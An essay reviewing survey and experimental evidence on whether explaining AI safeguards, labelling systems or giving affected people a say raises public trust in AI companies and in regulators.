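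In *Do Citizens Agree with the EU AI Act?*, Lima, Gil Gasiola and colleagues (2026) tested whether the public's views of AI risk match the categories in European law. The AI Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, imposes requirements on high-risk systems, and encourages the makers of minimal-risk systems to follow voluntary standards. The researchers listed AI applications, and the two lawyers among them assigned each to one of these three tiers and dropped the unclear cases. They then asked 1,421 laypeople in Germany, Spain, France and the United States about the 48 systems in the study.

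Participants saw a moderate risk in all 48 systems, whatever their legal tier. They wanted all of them regulated, including those the Act leaves to voluntary standards, but they mostly opposed bans, even for systems the Act prohibits.

One interpretation is that laypeople can't tell a dangerous system from a fairly harmless one, in which case a regulator could help by explaining the difference. Another is that they understand the difference well enough and still want minimum standards for everything, so explaining the tiers would help them understand the policy but not accept it.

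An earlier consultation gives some support to the second interpretation. In 2020 the European Commission asked whether mandatory requirements should apply only to high-risk systems. Lima and colleagues report that 55% of business respondents agreed, compared with 39% of citizens, even though the questions steered people towards agreement. The 406 citizens who answered had at least some interest in the proposal, so ignorance is a less plausible explanation for their doubts. But they had chosen to take part, and may have differed from other citizens.

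### Why familiar users are friendlier

YouGov's poll on AI companies provides the strongest statistical support for the idea that familiarity reduces hostility. Hale reports that 41% of daily AI users viewed the companies positively and 34% negatively. (etailment gives the negative share as 34% in one place and 39% in another, but both are below the positive share.) Negative views rose to 52% among weekly users, 55% among less frequent users, 69% among former users and 76% among people who had never used AI. These differences were larger than those by age, gender or politics.

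There are at least three ways to account for this:

- Using AI improves people's opinion of the companies.
- People who already like the companies are more willing to use their products.
- Something else causes both. A programmer whose employer pays for AI tools, and whose salary has gone up, has a reason to use AI every day and a reason to like it.

The former users may have turned against the companies after a bad experience with AI, or they may have always disliked the companies and stopped using AI at the first excuse. One survey of different people at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

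Advocates often assume, without arguing for it, that using AI makes people more supportive of it. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes a British poll commissioned by a technology trade association. Net support for letting AI models learn from online content was 37 points among AI users and 14 points in the whole population. The association concluded that the political case for AI-friendly rules would strengthen as use grew, which follows only if new users come to think like existing ones.

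If the first account is right and a tenth of the population moved from never using AI to using it daily, those people would adopt the views that daily users now hold. Since 76% of people who never use AI and 34% of daily users hold negative views, the national figure would fall by 0.10 × (76 − 34) = 4.2 percentage points. If the second account is right, the same change in use would leave the national figure where it was, and daily users would become less friendly on average as more sceptics joined them.

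Public opinion has mostly moved against the view that explaining AI governance earns legitimacy. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and the share who interacted with it several times a day rose from 22% to 31% between early 2024 and mid-2025, but concern did not fall. Laughlin (2026), in *AI Trust Report 2026*, found that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then weakened while use kept rising. Young Americans are more likely than older Americans to use AI, and only their concern is still rising.

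This counts against the view that familiarity will solve the problem, but it doesn't refute the softening effect. Using AI might make each person slightly less hostile to it while bad news about jobs makes everyone much more hostile. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or, better, randomly assign who receives information or uses AI.

Most British adults in YouGov's June survey had an unfavourable view of social media companies, though only 9% never used social media. The heaviest users were much less critical than the lightest, with 36% unfavourable against 67%. AI companies could likewise end up unpopular with most people even if nearly everyone uses their products.

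### How much knowledge could explain

Researchers have studied the link between knowledge and attitudes for much longer in science generally than in AI. In *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures* (2008), Allum, Sturgis and colleagues pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries. After allowing for other differences between people, they found a small positive correlation between knowledge of scientific facts and favourable attitudes to science. The correlation varied little between countries but rather more between fields of science.

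A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other statistically accounts for. Social scientists commonly call a correlation of about 0.1 small. If knowledge and attitude have a correlation of that size, differences in knowledge account for about 1% of the variation in attitude (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). The other 99% reflects people's values, interests and experience, as well as measurement error.

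"One per cent" makes the relationship sound weaker than it is. If half the public is well informed and 50% of the public likes science, a correlation of 0.1 means that 55% of the well-informed half likes it, compared with 45% of the other half. Bringing the less informed half up to the level of the rest would then raise overall support from 50% to 55%, provided that knowledge caused the entire difference. A five-point gain would matter politically, but it would not turn a hostile public into a friendly one.

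Gallup's polls are more directly relevant to AI than tests of textbook science are. In 2023, Bentley University and Gallup suggested that a "knowledge deficit" might explain people's lack of trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, an explanation close to the original deficit model. The share of respondents who called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but trust in businesses to use it responsibly was still only 27% in 2026.

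In the 2024 Bentley University and Gallup survey, 31% of the most knowledgeable respondents thought AI did more harm than good, and 22% thought it did more good than harm. In the whole sample, the figures were 31% and 13%. The most knowledgeable were therefore more likely to see AI as a net benefit, but equally likely to see it as a net harm. Nearly 70% of those who called themselves extremely knowledgeable distrusted businesses with AI, compared with 77% of the whole sample.

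All of this evidence comes from self-ratings, which may measure confidence as much as knowledge. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found no similar increase. In March 2026, 45% of Americans said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 47% a year earlier. The same report found that views of AI became more negative over that period. If self-rated knowledge was flat, an increase in knowledge can't explain that change.

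### Which hostility an explanation could reach

People can distrust AI itself, the companies that make it, or the governments that are supposed to control it. Better explanations would help with some of these kinds of distrust more than others.

Fear of AI is partly fear for jobs. Pew Research Center found that 71% of Americans expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next two decades. A company can fully explain its tests for dangerous capabilities without addressing this worry. An expert could not honestly just tell people they are mistaken, either, since in the earlier surveys that Stanford HAI cites, 39% of AI experts also expected fewer jobs and only 19% expected more. Explanation is more likely to reassure someone who wrongly believes that nobody tests new models.

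GlobeScan's *Why AI Companies Face Uneven Societal Trust across Markets* finds that technology and computer companies rank near the top of all sectors for trust in Britain and the United States, while AI companies rank much lower. General hostility to technology therefore can't explain the gap. Low trust in AI companies is also a problem when they explain themselves, because their explanations depend on their credibility.

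Party politics matters too. Axios (2026) reports that the gap between Republicans and Democrats in OpenAI's reputation score grew from one point in 2024 to twelve in 2026, with Republicans viewing the company more favourably. Supporters of both parties can read the same system cards, so the quality of those documents is unlikely to explain the gap.

Trust in governments to regulate AI varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI reports that 31% of Americans trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in the survey. The average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%. Even so, more Americans fear that federal rules won't go far enough (41%) than fear that they will go too far (27%). The British public might find government no more convincing than companies on AI. City AM's *Britain is using AI, but wants a human boss* cites research by the consultancy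 EY in which 43% of consumers trusted companies to manage AI-related data effectively and 41% trusted governments.

Explanation looks most promising where a strong law already exists, people don't know about it, and they would find it reassuring if they did. That could be true of parts of the European Union. It is less likely in Britain, where the Ada Lovelace Institute blamed the government for failing to legislate, or in the United States, where the main national arrangement is a voluntary accord. Where a government hasn't passed a law, explanation can't provide the comfort people say one would give them.

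### Does feeling unrepresented mean wanting a say?

Half of respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey did not feel that current decisions about AI represented their views and values. This is the best polling evidence of a demand for a voice, but it does not show that half the country wants to take part. Someone who feels unrepresented may want a different government or a tougher regulator but have no wish to attend a meeting, as the stealth-democracy thesis would predict.

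National averages can also hide greater concern within particular groups. The survey deliberately included extra people from low-income, digitally excluded and ethnic minority backgrounds. Some 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents were concerned about facial recognition in policing, compared with 39% of the general population. People also cannot easily opt out of the issue by avoiding AI. In a June 2026 King's College London survey of 2,055 UK adults, 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

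Even a clear demand for a voice would not show that having one changes what people accept. The 65% who said that appeals would make them more comfortable were predicting their reaction to a procedure that most of them had probably never used. They might be reassured that they could appeal, or infuriated if they lost. Likewise, people who feel unrepresented might accept an unwelcome decision more readily after someone had listened to them, or resent it more because they had spoken and lost.

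## Experiments that tell people about safeguards, rules and risks

Experiments, unlike polls, can show whether an explanation changes what people think. Researchers randomly choose which participants read a text, so readers and non-readers should otherwise be alike on average. If the readers end up more trusting, the text is probably the reason.

### Promises about government AI in Belgium

Two Belgian survey experiments provide the closest test of the claim that explaining AI governance earns public legitimacy. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest asked whether a government could convince citizens that a particular AI project deserved their trust.

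All participants read about three hypothetical federal projects. One would spot damaged roads, one would predict which tax returns were likely to be fraudulent, and one would track mobile phones at events so that emergency services knew where to expect trouble. Everyone also read a warning that independent experts had questions about privacy and data security, and that it is not always clear why a complex AI program reaches a decision. The control groups read nothing more. The other groups also read one or more texts about safeguards:

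| Experiment | Safeguard | What the text promised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Law | Independent data lawyers will supervise the projects, and a legal basis will set out what government bodies can use AI for. |
| First | Ethics | Decisions must be completely explainable, and AI must serve citizens, for instance by detecting major fraud but not minor mistakes. |
| First | Data (two versions) | The government will use only data it has gathered itself, or only anonymised data from private businesses. |
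| Second | Human review | Civil servants who understand AI will evaluate its output before anyone takes a final decision. |
| Second | Fairness | Civil servants will study every project for possible discrimination and add strict checks where the risk is high. |
| Second | Security | A tamper-proof record will show who has tried to access the data. |

The first experiment had 12 groups (2 × 2 × 3), because the legal and ethical texts could each be present or absent, and the data text could be absent or take either of two forms. The second had eight groups, because its three texts could each be present or absent.

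The texts made very little difference in either experiment. In the second, the information on fairness and security may have led to a small improvement, but Kleizen and colleagues did not consider this effect robust.

Participants' existing attitudes predicted their answers far better. People who worried about privacy trusted the projects less, supported them less and were less willing to provide data. People who used AI in their jobs were no more trusting than anyone else, which counts somewhat against the idea that frequent users like AI companies more because they are familiar with AI. Some participants drew on personal experience in their written comments, including one who recalled losing benefits because a computer had mixed up a date between them and their mother.

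This doesn't prove that strong attitudes make explanation useless. The researchers didn't assign the attitudes at random, and some of them are very close to what the researchers were trying to predict. For example, a person who worries about privacy will naturally dislike a plan to track mobile phones. Prior attitudes could also account for most of the differences between people even if a good explanation moved everyone a little.

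The researchers' interviews suggest a reason for the weak effects. Governments and their private partners were generally optimistic that better safeguards in a project would make people trust it. Campaign groups tended not to evaluate individual projects. They relied on a general idea of how governments use AI, and much of it came from well-known scandals. If ordinary citizens think in the same way, hearing that three new projects have good safeguards will do little to change their minds.

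Another possible reason is that the texts were mostly promises. The government said that it would hire lawyers and check for discrimination, but participants saw no case in which a lawyer had stopped a project or a check had found a problem. Much of what AI companies publish about their governance also consists of promises. But a system card that reports a failed test and explains what the company changed gives readers something more like evidence. The Belgian experiments did not test texts of that kind.

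### What a null result can show

A null result means the experiment didn't detect a difference, which is weaker than showing that there isn't one. How much weaker depends on the experiment's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

Suppose researchers divide 1,200 people equally among 12 groups (invented figures, not the Belgian sample sizes). If they compare two groups of 100, the smallest effect they have an 80% chance of detecting is about 2.8 × √(2/100) = 0.40 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary. If half of the control group trusted the project, an effect that large would raise the share to about 66%, and the researchers could easily miss anything smaller.

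They can detect smaller effects by comparing everyone who read the legal text with everyone who did not, whatever else those people read. That gives two groups of 600, and the smallest effect they could reliably detect falls to about 0.16 standard deviations, which would raise the share from 50% to about 56%. They would still probably miss a real increase from 50% to 54%. They would need about 3,100 people, split between two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

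A four-point gain could still matter to a government. The Belgian experiments are evidence mainly against large and immediate effects. Kleizen and colleagues interpret them similarly, warning officials not to expect "short-term wonders". They suggest that safeguards may be more useful for preventing the scandals that damage trust.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. A text about checks for discrimination might reassure people who already feared discrimination and alarm people who had never thought about it, leaving the average almost unchanged.

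Several features of the design limit what we can infer about frontier AI:

- **Participants read the texts once.** Real trust may grow over years, as people hear about an inspection that found something and a regulator that acted on it. On the other hand, a real announcement would not reach everyone, as the experiment's text did.
- **The projects were hypothetical.** Nobody's own tax return depended on the answer. Someone facing an actual fraud investigation might care a great deal about whether a civil servant had reviewed the case.
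- **The speaker was a government.** One Belgian participant trusted the government's use of AI more than the private sector's. Companies may have more room for improvement, or they may find that people believe them even less.

### Benefits and risks in a British experiment

Information can change answers about trust when it describes a very different situation. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, analysed the answers of 1,198 people in the UK. Each person read three descriptions of public services, on tax, welfare benefits and bail, and had to stay on each page for at least 30 seconds. The sample matched the population on sex, age and political affiliation, but it came from an online panel and was not random.

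For each service, chance determined which of five descriptions a person saw. In the tax case, the baseline description had officials checking returns by hand, slowly and with occasional mistakes. A second version had an AI system that checked each return in seconds, so that refunds came faster and administration cost less. The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a risk:

- **Dependency:** the tax office has laid off so many auditors that the remaining ones can hardly correct the AI.
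- **Contestability:** officials approve most of the AI's decisions without review, and a citizen must go to court to have the right to a human one.
- **Assessability:** the manufacturer keeps the system's criteria secret, and the AI gives no reasons.

After each description, participants rated how much they trusted government and how much they felt they were losing control over government decisions, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the change from the human baseline across all three services.

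| Description | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI with benefits | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| Benefits and dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| Benefits and weak contestability | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| Benefits and weak assessability | −0.55 | +1.29 |

Hearing about efficient AI therefore made people trust the government more but feel less in control. An official who measured only trust would have missed the second effect. In a pre-test with 301 other people, even the version that mentioned only benefits made participants more likely to say it was hard to scrutinise how the government reached its decisions.

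The risks also had a larger effect than first appears in the table. Each description that mentioned a risk also included all the benefits, so the effect of adding the risk is the difference between that description and the one with benefits alone. For dependency, that is a fall of 1.02 points, twice the gain from efficiency.

The overall results varied more across services. In the welfare case, trust fell by 0.24 points for dependency and 0.20 points for contestability, and neither fall was clearly distinguishable from zero. This may be because the human baseline described waits of four to six weeks and applicants in hardship, so even a flawed AI system may not have looked much worse.

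I am cautious about treating the efficiency result as support for explanation. Participants compared a slow service with a fast one, and one of the two questions about trust was whether the government makes "quick and good decisions". Someone who had just imagined a faster tax office was almost bound to give a higher score, so the experiment shows only that people like better services.

The risk results have a similar problem. The people who read about secret criteria had to imagine a worse system, in which a manufacturer refused to disclose its rules and nobody could check them, rather than read a franker account of the same system. It was reasonable for them to trust the worse system less. An honest authority that ran such a system would have to change it to restore trust, because describing it more clearly would not be enough.

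Wuttke and colleagues recommend that policymakers address these risks openly. That may be good advice, but they did not test it. Testing it would require another version of the experiment, in which the government admitted the risk and then described a credible remedy, such as a quick appeal to a human official. The outcome is hard to predict, because in the Belgian experiments promised safeguards did little to improve people's views after a warning. An enforceable right of appeal might well do more than a promise of good conduct.

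### News about AI

In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 American adults short science news articles on language, medicine and dating in March and April 2024. Some read about AI, including a chatbot that serves as a romantic companion and an algorithm that detects cervical cancer. The others read about scientific advances in the same three fields that did not involve AI.

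Readers trusted the AI advances less. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in personal relationships. Of the feelings and beliefs studied as possible explanations, fear mattered most in language, excitement in medicine, and the expected benefit to society in dating.

This was a careful experiment with a sample representative of American adults, but we can't tell from it whether learning about AI raised or lowered trust, because every participant read some news. Suppose trust averaged 50 out of 100 among people who read news about AI and 60 among the others. That ten-point gap could mean that AI news raised trust by ten points, if people who had read nothing would have scored 40, or that it lowered trust by five, if they would have scored 55.

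The articles also differed in more than whether they involved AI. A reader might distrust a romantic chatbot because of the romance, but feel differently about an AI system that suggested restaurants for a first date.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, assigned 2,142 Americans to read either nothing or one of four messages about AI's effect on the environment. Each message was either positive (AI saves energy) or negative (AI uses enormous amounts of it), and came from either a scientist or a journalist.

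Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The positive messages raised the average rating by 20.5 points and the negative ones lowered it by 29.4. A short text can substantially change what people believe about the specific subject it covers.

The effects on policy support were much smaller, as critics of the deficit model would expect. On another scale from −100 to 100, the negative messages raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points. The positive messages lowered it by 4.2 points, although that could have been chance.

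People who read the negative messages also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by 10.5 points, while the positive messages had no clear effect on this. But the positive text concerned efficient buildings and the negative text concerned AI in general, so people may have applied each message to the subject it was about, as Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore doesn't establish that a scandal about energy use would damage AI's whole reputation while an equally large success would not repair it.

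It hardly mattered whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist, but neither was an AI company defending its own record, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a company would be equally persuasive. Every version of the message also lowered people's ratings of how well informed they were about AI and the environment, by between 3.7 and 5.3 points on a 100-point scale, apparently because they had learned that the subject was more complicated than they had thought. This is a further reason to be wary of surveys that use people's own ratings of their knowledge.

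### Labels and explanations for users

Most users will never read an audit, so some researchers have proposed a simple label showing that an AI system has passed one. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026) tested labels for "trustworthy AI" in three experiments. The labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them, and labels that listed the principles behind the certificate worked better than plain ones.

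In the first experiment, 128 participants saw an AI system either with or without a label. They joined through social media and direct messages, were about 28 years old on average, and mostly had university degrees. We can't infer from this sample how the general public would respond, though the same basic effect appeared in all three experiments.

These results are more encouraging for explanation than the Belgian ones. But a label, unlike a government's promise, implies that an outside body has checked the product and could have refused to certify it. The outcome is also closer to a decision to buy than to political acceptance, since someone may be happy to use a certified chatbot while objecting to the data centre that runs it.

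The experiments varied the label but not the quality of the system behind it, so they show that people respond to labels, not that they can tell a good label from a bad one. A worthless certificate with an attractive design might raise trust just as much, which would be a failure by O'Neill's standard. In *Human Trust in AI*, a review of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) makes the related point that the value of AI depends on whether people rely on it appropriately.

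de Almeida and colleagues also found that people who had seen a labelled system trusted unlabelled ones less. This could help the public if careful developers got the label and careless ones did not. If the certificate cost a great deal, it would mainly punish small developers who could not afford it, however safe their products were.

Explanations can also increase trust when they concern the advice an AI system gives to its user. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* reports a representative survey experiment with 717 people, based on a mock version of a real system used by the Dutch police. The experiment tested explanations of the procedure, the rationale, and both. All three increased trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation.

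In a dissertation on trust in AI, Scharowski calls the wider evidence that explanations increase trust inconclusive. The Dutch result still fits Kleizen and colleagues' suggestion that information is more likely to affect trust among people with a specific connection to a project. Someone deciding whether to follow advice can immediately use the reason behind it, unlike someone reading about three federal projects in a survey.

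### Companies that say they explain

The experiment most favourable to explanation by companies comes from Singapore. In February 2024, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025, *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*) asked 600 people to rate hypothetical AI companies. The companies varied on five features, each with three levels: attitude to society, the standards followed, training data, the reliability of the technology, and how fully the company explained that technology. Each participant rated 40 companies, and the researchers discarded the first 13 as practice.

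Explanation had the largest effect. A company that fully explained how its technology worked scored 1.82 points more than one that explained nothing, and a selective explanation added 0.87 points. Following international standards instead of the company's own added 0.62 points. British respondents to the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey had put law ahead of information, but the companies in Singapore followed industry standards, which are weaker than laws.

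Listening to customers also raised a company's score. A company that saw how its technology could benefit society and took account of customer feedback scored 1.52 points more than one that did neither. A company that saw the benefits but ignored feedback scored 0.69 points more, so listening to feedback added about 0.8 points. Feedback and full explanation together raised the score by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, taking account of customer feedback is much less than giving affected groups a recognised voice.

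The main difficulty is that participants in this experiment never received an explanation. They read a sentence saying that the company provided full explanations, and then rated the company. The result therefore shows that people approve of companies that explain themselves, but not whether the explanations would persuade them. For example, a person might give a company credit for publishing a system card, but lose trust after reading what the model did in testing.

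The ratings may well overstate the effect, too. The descriptions were lists with no product, scandal or news story attached, and a participant who has to rate dozens of them may give high ratings to anything that sounds good. The researchers recruited through Telegram groups and thought that the sample probably contained a higher share of students than the general population. Still, this was the only experiment here that asked directly about AI companies, and its result conflicts with the Belgian one. People may well want companies to explain themselves even if a particular explanation does little to change their view of those companies.

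### Facts that answer a person's own reasons

The best evidence that explanation can change minds comes from research on conspiracy theories. A 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that a conversation with an AI model substantially reduced belief in them, by 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in its two experiments. Many psychologists had thought that facts would do little to change these beliefs, because people held them out of motive, loyalty or distrust of official sources.

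In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same researchers, Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tried to find out why. They recruited 2,193 Americans online across two experiments. Each person described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave reasons for believing it. The AI summarised the belief in a sentence, and the person rated how true that sentence was from 0 to 100. The AI then presented evidence against the belief in a conversation, and the person rated the same sentence again.

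The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. They warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds and told others they would have a debate. They also instructed the AI to inform without trying to persuade, or to give answers about half as long. In the second experiment, some participants received a single message written for them instead of a conversation, and a control group had a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

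The effect persisted through all these changes. It fell substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade people without facts or arguments. In participants' own accounts, larger changes of mind were also linked to factual argument, not to rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. Costello and colleagues conclude that the AI works mainly by supplying relevant evidence, and that a human with the same evidence might do as well.

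The claim that the other features did not matter is based on null results, so the earlier warning about power applies. The researchers planned the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect, so they could easily have missed one that reduced it by a fifth. It is fair to conclude that facts were the most important ingredient, but friendliness and apparent neutrality may also have contributed.

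This result supports one-way communication more than it supports the classical deficit model. A single message was enough, as Peters might have hoped. But the AI could supply the missing fact only after the participant had explained what they believed and why, whereas people who write ordinary public statements answer the questions they expect.

### From false beliefs to distrusted institutions

The same method would probably work on people who distrust AI companies or their regulators because of a false belief. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that nobody outside a company tests its models. An AI model, or a well-informed human, could tell her which outside body tested the latest model and what it found. The conspiracy studies suggest that this kind of specific answer can work even when people know that someone is trying to persuade them.

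The Belgian texts gave no such answer. Everyone in a group read the same text, so a participant worried about discrimination might have read only about lawyers or a tamper-proof log. The texts may have failed because they addressed the wrong worry, and tailored versions might have done better.

There are several reasons to expect less success with distrust in general, though. Costello and colleagues studied conspiracy beliefs, and evidence clearly contradicts many of the popular ones. Distrust of a company is not necessarily mistaken. If a man thinks a developer will weaken its safeguards when a competitor gets ahead, existing records can't prove him wrong, because the event he fears hasn't happened yet. The most relevant evidence might even support him.

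The evidence also comes from a different source. People can check what a chatbot says about the moon landing against independent records, and they have no obvious reason to suspect bias. When a chatbot defends the company that owns it, the company has an obvious interest in the answer, and much of the evidence will come from its own tests. Some participants in the 2026 study knew that the AI was meant to persuade them, but that is different from knowing that an AI is defending its owner. An independent body might have to supply the facts for the method to work.

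Finally, the researchers measured whether people believed a statement, and legitimacy requires more than belief. The woman in the example might accept that an outside body tested the model and still think the company had no right to release it. Experiments that teach people the science of genetically modified food show the same gap between learning and approval.

I expect tailored facts to change specific false beliefs about AI governance, sometimes by a lot, but to affect trust less, and acceptance of an unwelcome decision less still. This is a guess, but it fits Brodeur and colleagues' finding that large changes in belief about AI's environmental impact produced only small changes in support for regulation.

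### An experiment on frontier AI governance

None of these experiments explained how frontier AI is governed, such as how a leading developer tests a new model, who audits the developer, or what a regulator can do if the tests go badly. The Belgian experiments came closest, because their texts described legal and institutional safeguards, but they concerned a government's modest uses of AI. Lahusen and colleagues argued in 2024 that researchers should study trust in AI applications, administrative practices and regulatory systems together, instead of concentrating on the algorithm. Most evidence on explanation still concerns AI products or their effects.

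Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty. They could ask a large sample of the public what worries them about a named AI company, then randomly assign each person to one of four groups. The first group would read about an unrelated subject, and the second would read the company's general summary of its safeguards. In the third, each person would receive an accurate answer to the worry they had named. The fourth would receive the same kind of answer, with the same content, from an independent body.

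The participants would then learn of a decision many would dislike, such as the release of a model that might replace some of their jobs. The researchers could measure what participants had learned, whether they trusted the company more, and whether they accepted that it had the right to decide, then ask again a month later. Some of the answers given to participants should include bad news, because otherwise a rise in trust could mean only that the answers had worked as advertising.

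Such an experiment would still leave out people who received a good explanation and wanted to reply. Deliberative events let people reply, but they combine information with discussion. A cleaner test of what having a say adds would change only who takes part in the decision.

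## Experiments that vary who takes part in a decision

Researchers can test the effect of having a say by giving some people a say and others none, then imposing the same kind of decision on everyone. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published the best-known experiment of this type in 1990. Students worked on a scheduling task, and an experimenter set each of them a target. One group could not comment on the target. A second gave its views before the experimenter decided. A third heard the target first and could comment only when it was too late to change it.

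The third group separates the effect of control over the result from the effect of the standing that a hearing confers. This group had no influence, yet it judged the procedure fairer than the silent group did. The second group gave the highest ratings. A hearing therefore mattered even without influence, and the chance of influence, or at least the hope of it, mattered more.

If an AI company cynically applied this finding by holding hearings after it had made its decision, I doubt they would work as well as in the laboratory. The students had very little at stake and no particular reason to suspect the experimenter's motives, whereas neighbours invited to comment on a data centre after construction has begun may well feel insulted.

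People may also value a chance to be heard even if they never use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory study of 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. If this holds more widely, a regulator should not conclude from an empty public meeting that nobody valued the chance to speak.

### Does the result matter more than the procedure?

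Rating a procedure as fair is different from accepting the decision it produces. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) agree that central parts of procedural fairness theory are true but argue that democratic governments can do little to win acceptance by changing their procedures. Whether people accept a decision depends mainly on whether they got what they wanted.

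Part of their case is that an authority can control how it runs a hearing, but not whether the losers think it was fair. The members of a trade union that loses a dispute over automation, for example, might call the hearing a sham. In a survey, people who thought the hearing was fair would be much more likely to accept the decision, but some of them would think it was fair because they had won. An experiment that assigns the procedure at random avoids this problem, and its estimated effect will usually be smaller than the survey suggests.

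Esaiasson and other colleagues found signs of this bias when they combined a survey experiment with a case study of a real decision. Citizens rewarded politicians who responded to them, provided they were convinced that the politicians had paid attention. Listening and explaining did more for acceptance than simply following majority opinion. But people who had lost found it hard to believe that anyone had responded to them. This is a problem for supporters of voice, because a voice is supposed to win over the losers. The study also gives some support to the case for explanation, since explaining, like listening, helped increase acceptance.

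The answer also depends on what researchers ask. *An integrative framework* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) reviewed earlier research and reported that outcome fairness has more influence on people's satisfaction with the result, while procedural fairness has more influence on what they think of the institution behind it. In a 1985 study by Tom Tyler and two colleagues, for example, outcome fairness accounted for almost twice as much of the variation in satisfaction with the outcome as procedural fairness did.

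This distinction matters for AI governance because perceived legitimacy is a belief about the institution. If a translator lost a dispute about machine translation at a regulator's hearing but still accepted the regulator's right to settle it, a researcher who asked her only about the decision would wrongly conclude that the hearing had failed.

Hannah Werner and Sofie Marien also object that researchers in this field often compare winners with losers, find a large gap, and conclude that participation has not solved the problem. They argue that researchers should instead compare people who lost after a participatory process with people who lost after an ordinary one. In their experiments, the losers saw the decision as more legitimate when citizens had taken part.

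Invented figures show how both sides can be right. The table gives the share who accept a decision.

| | Got what they wanted | Did not get it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials decide alone | 80% | 40% |
| Affected people have a say | 85% | 60% |

Winning raises acceptance by 40 points when officials decide alone and by 25 points when people have a say, an average of 32.5. Having a say raises acceptance by 5 points among winners and 20 among losers, an average of 12.5. From these figures, Esaiasson and colleagues could accurately report that the outcome matters more than twice as much as the procedure, and Werner and Marien that having a say wins over a third of the losers who would otherwise have refused. An authority that has already decided what it must do cannot turn losers into winners, so the useful figure for it is the share of losers won over by having a say.

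Research on workplaces suggests that real data often follow this pattern. *High procedural fairness*, an article on how employees react to decisions, describes a favourable outcome as mattering less to people's support when the procedure is fair. The table shows this as a fall in the gap from 40 points to 25.

The stakes may matter too. Before the March 2011 election in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate, researchers ran an online survey experiment comparing three ways of making a decision across five issues. Acceptance did not generally differ between the three, but voters preferred more immediate control over decisions that touched their core interests. An average over many issues would hide this preference, and the people an AI decision affects most are by definition those with core interests at stake.

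### Trading a say for a better algorithm

Most of the experiments on AI ask people to choose between arrangements rather than experience one. In *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens’ perception*, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022) ran two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 people, drawn from a pool representative of German adults up to age 74. For each of ten pairs of algorithms, participants chose one of the two or no algorithm. In the first experiment, the algorithm predicted burglaries for the police. The second added an algorithm that predicted skin cancer.

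The algorithms varied in four ways:

- **Stakeholder involvement:** none, asking stakeholders for their opinions, or asking for their consent.
- **Transparency:** only the software company understands how the algorithm works, the organisation using it has some insight, or independent experts test it thoroughly.
- **Effectiveness:** the algorithm anticipates 5, 10 or 15 of every 100 burglaries. Some people in the second experiment saw rates of 85, 90 or 95 instead, which are realistic for skin cancer but not for burglary.
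- **Cost:** 6, 12 or 18 euros per household per year.

Participants liked stakeholder involvement and transparency, but effectiveness influenced their choices most. They preferred a secret algorithm that predicted 10% of burglaries, with no stakeholder involvement and at the lowest cost, to having no algorithm.

The general public also does not seem to have valued stronger involvement more. People valued asking stakeholders for their consent about as much as asking for their opinions, although this is roughly the difference between real power and what Arnstein calls tokenism. Independent testing likewise did no better than letting the police see how the software worked, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that external auditors will impress the public.

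The researchers measured each feature's influence by estimating, from thousands of choices, how much it added to an algorithm's appeal on an artificial scale called utility. In the burglary experiment, each extra percentage point of effectiveness added about 0.15. Giving the police insight into the algorithm added about 0.675, as much as 4.5 extra percentage points of effectiveness (4.5 × 0.15).

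Two algorithms might cost the same and involve no stakeholders, but differ in secrecy and accuracy. Algorithm A is secret and predicts 10% of burglaries, while algorithm B is open to the police and predicts 5%. Compared with a secret algorithm that predicts 5%, A gains a utility of 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 from its five extra percentage points, and B gains 0.675 from its openness to the police. The difference is 0.075, and the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.075) converts it into a probability of about 0.52. Among people who pick one of the two, the model therefore predicts that 52% would choose A and 48% would choose B. If A predicted 15% of burglaries instead, the difference would be 0.825 and about 70% would choose A.

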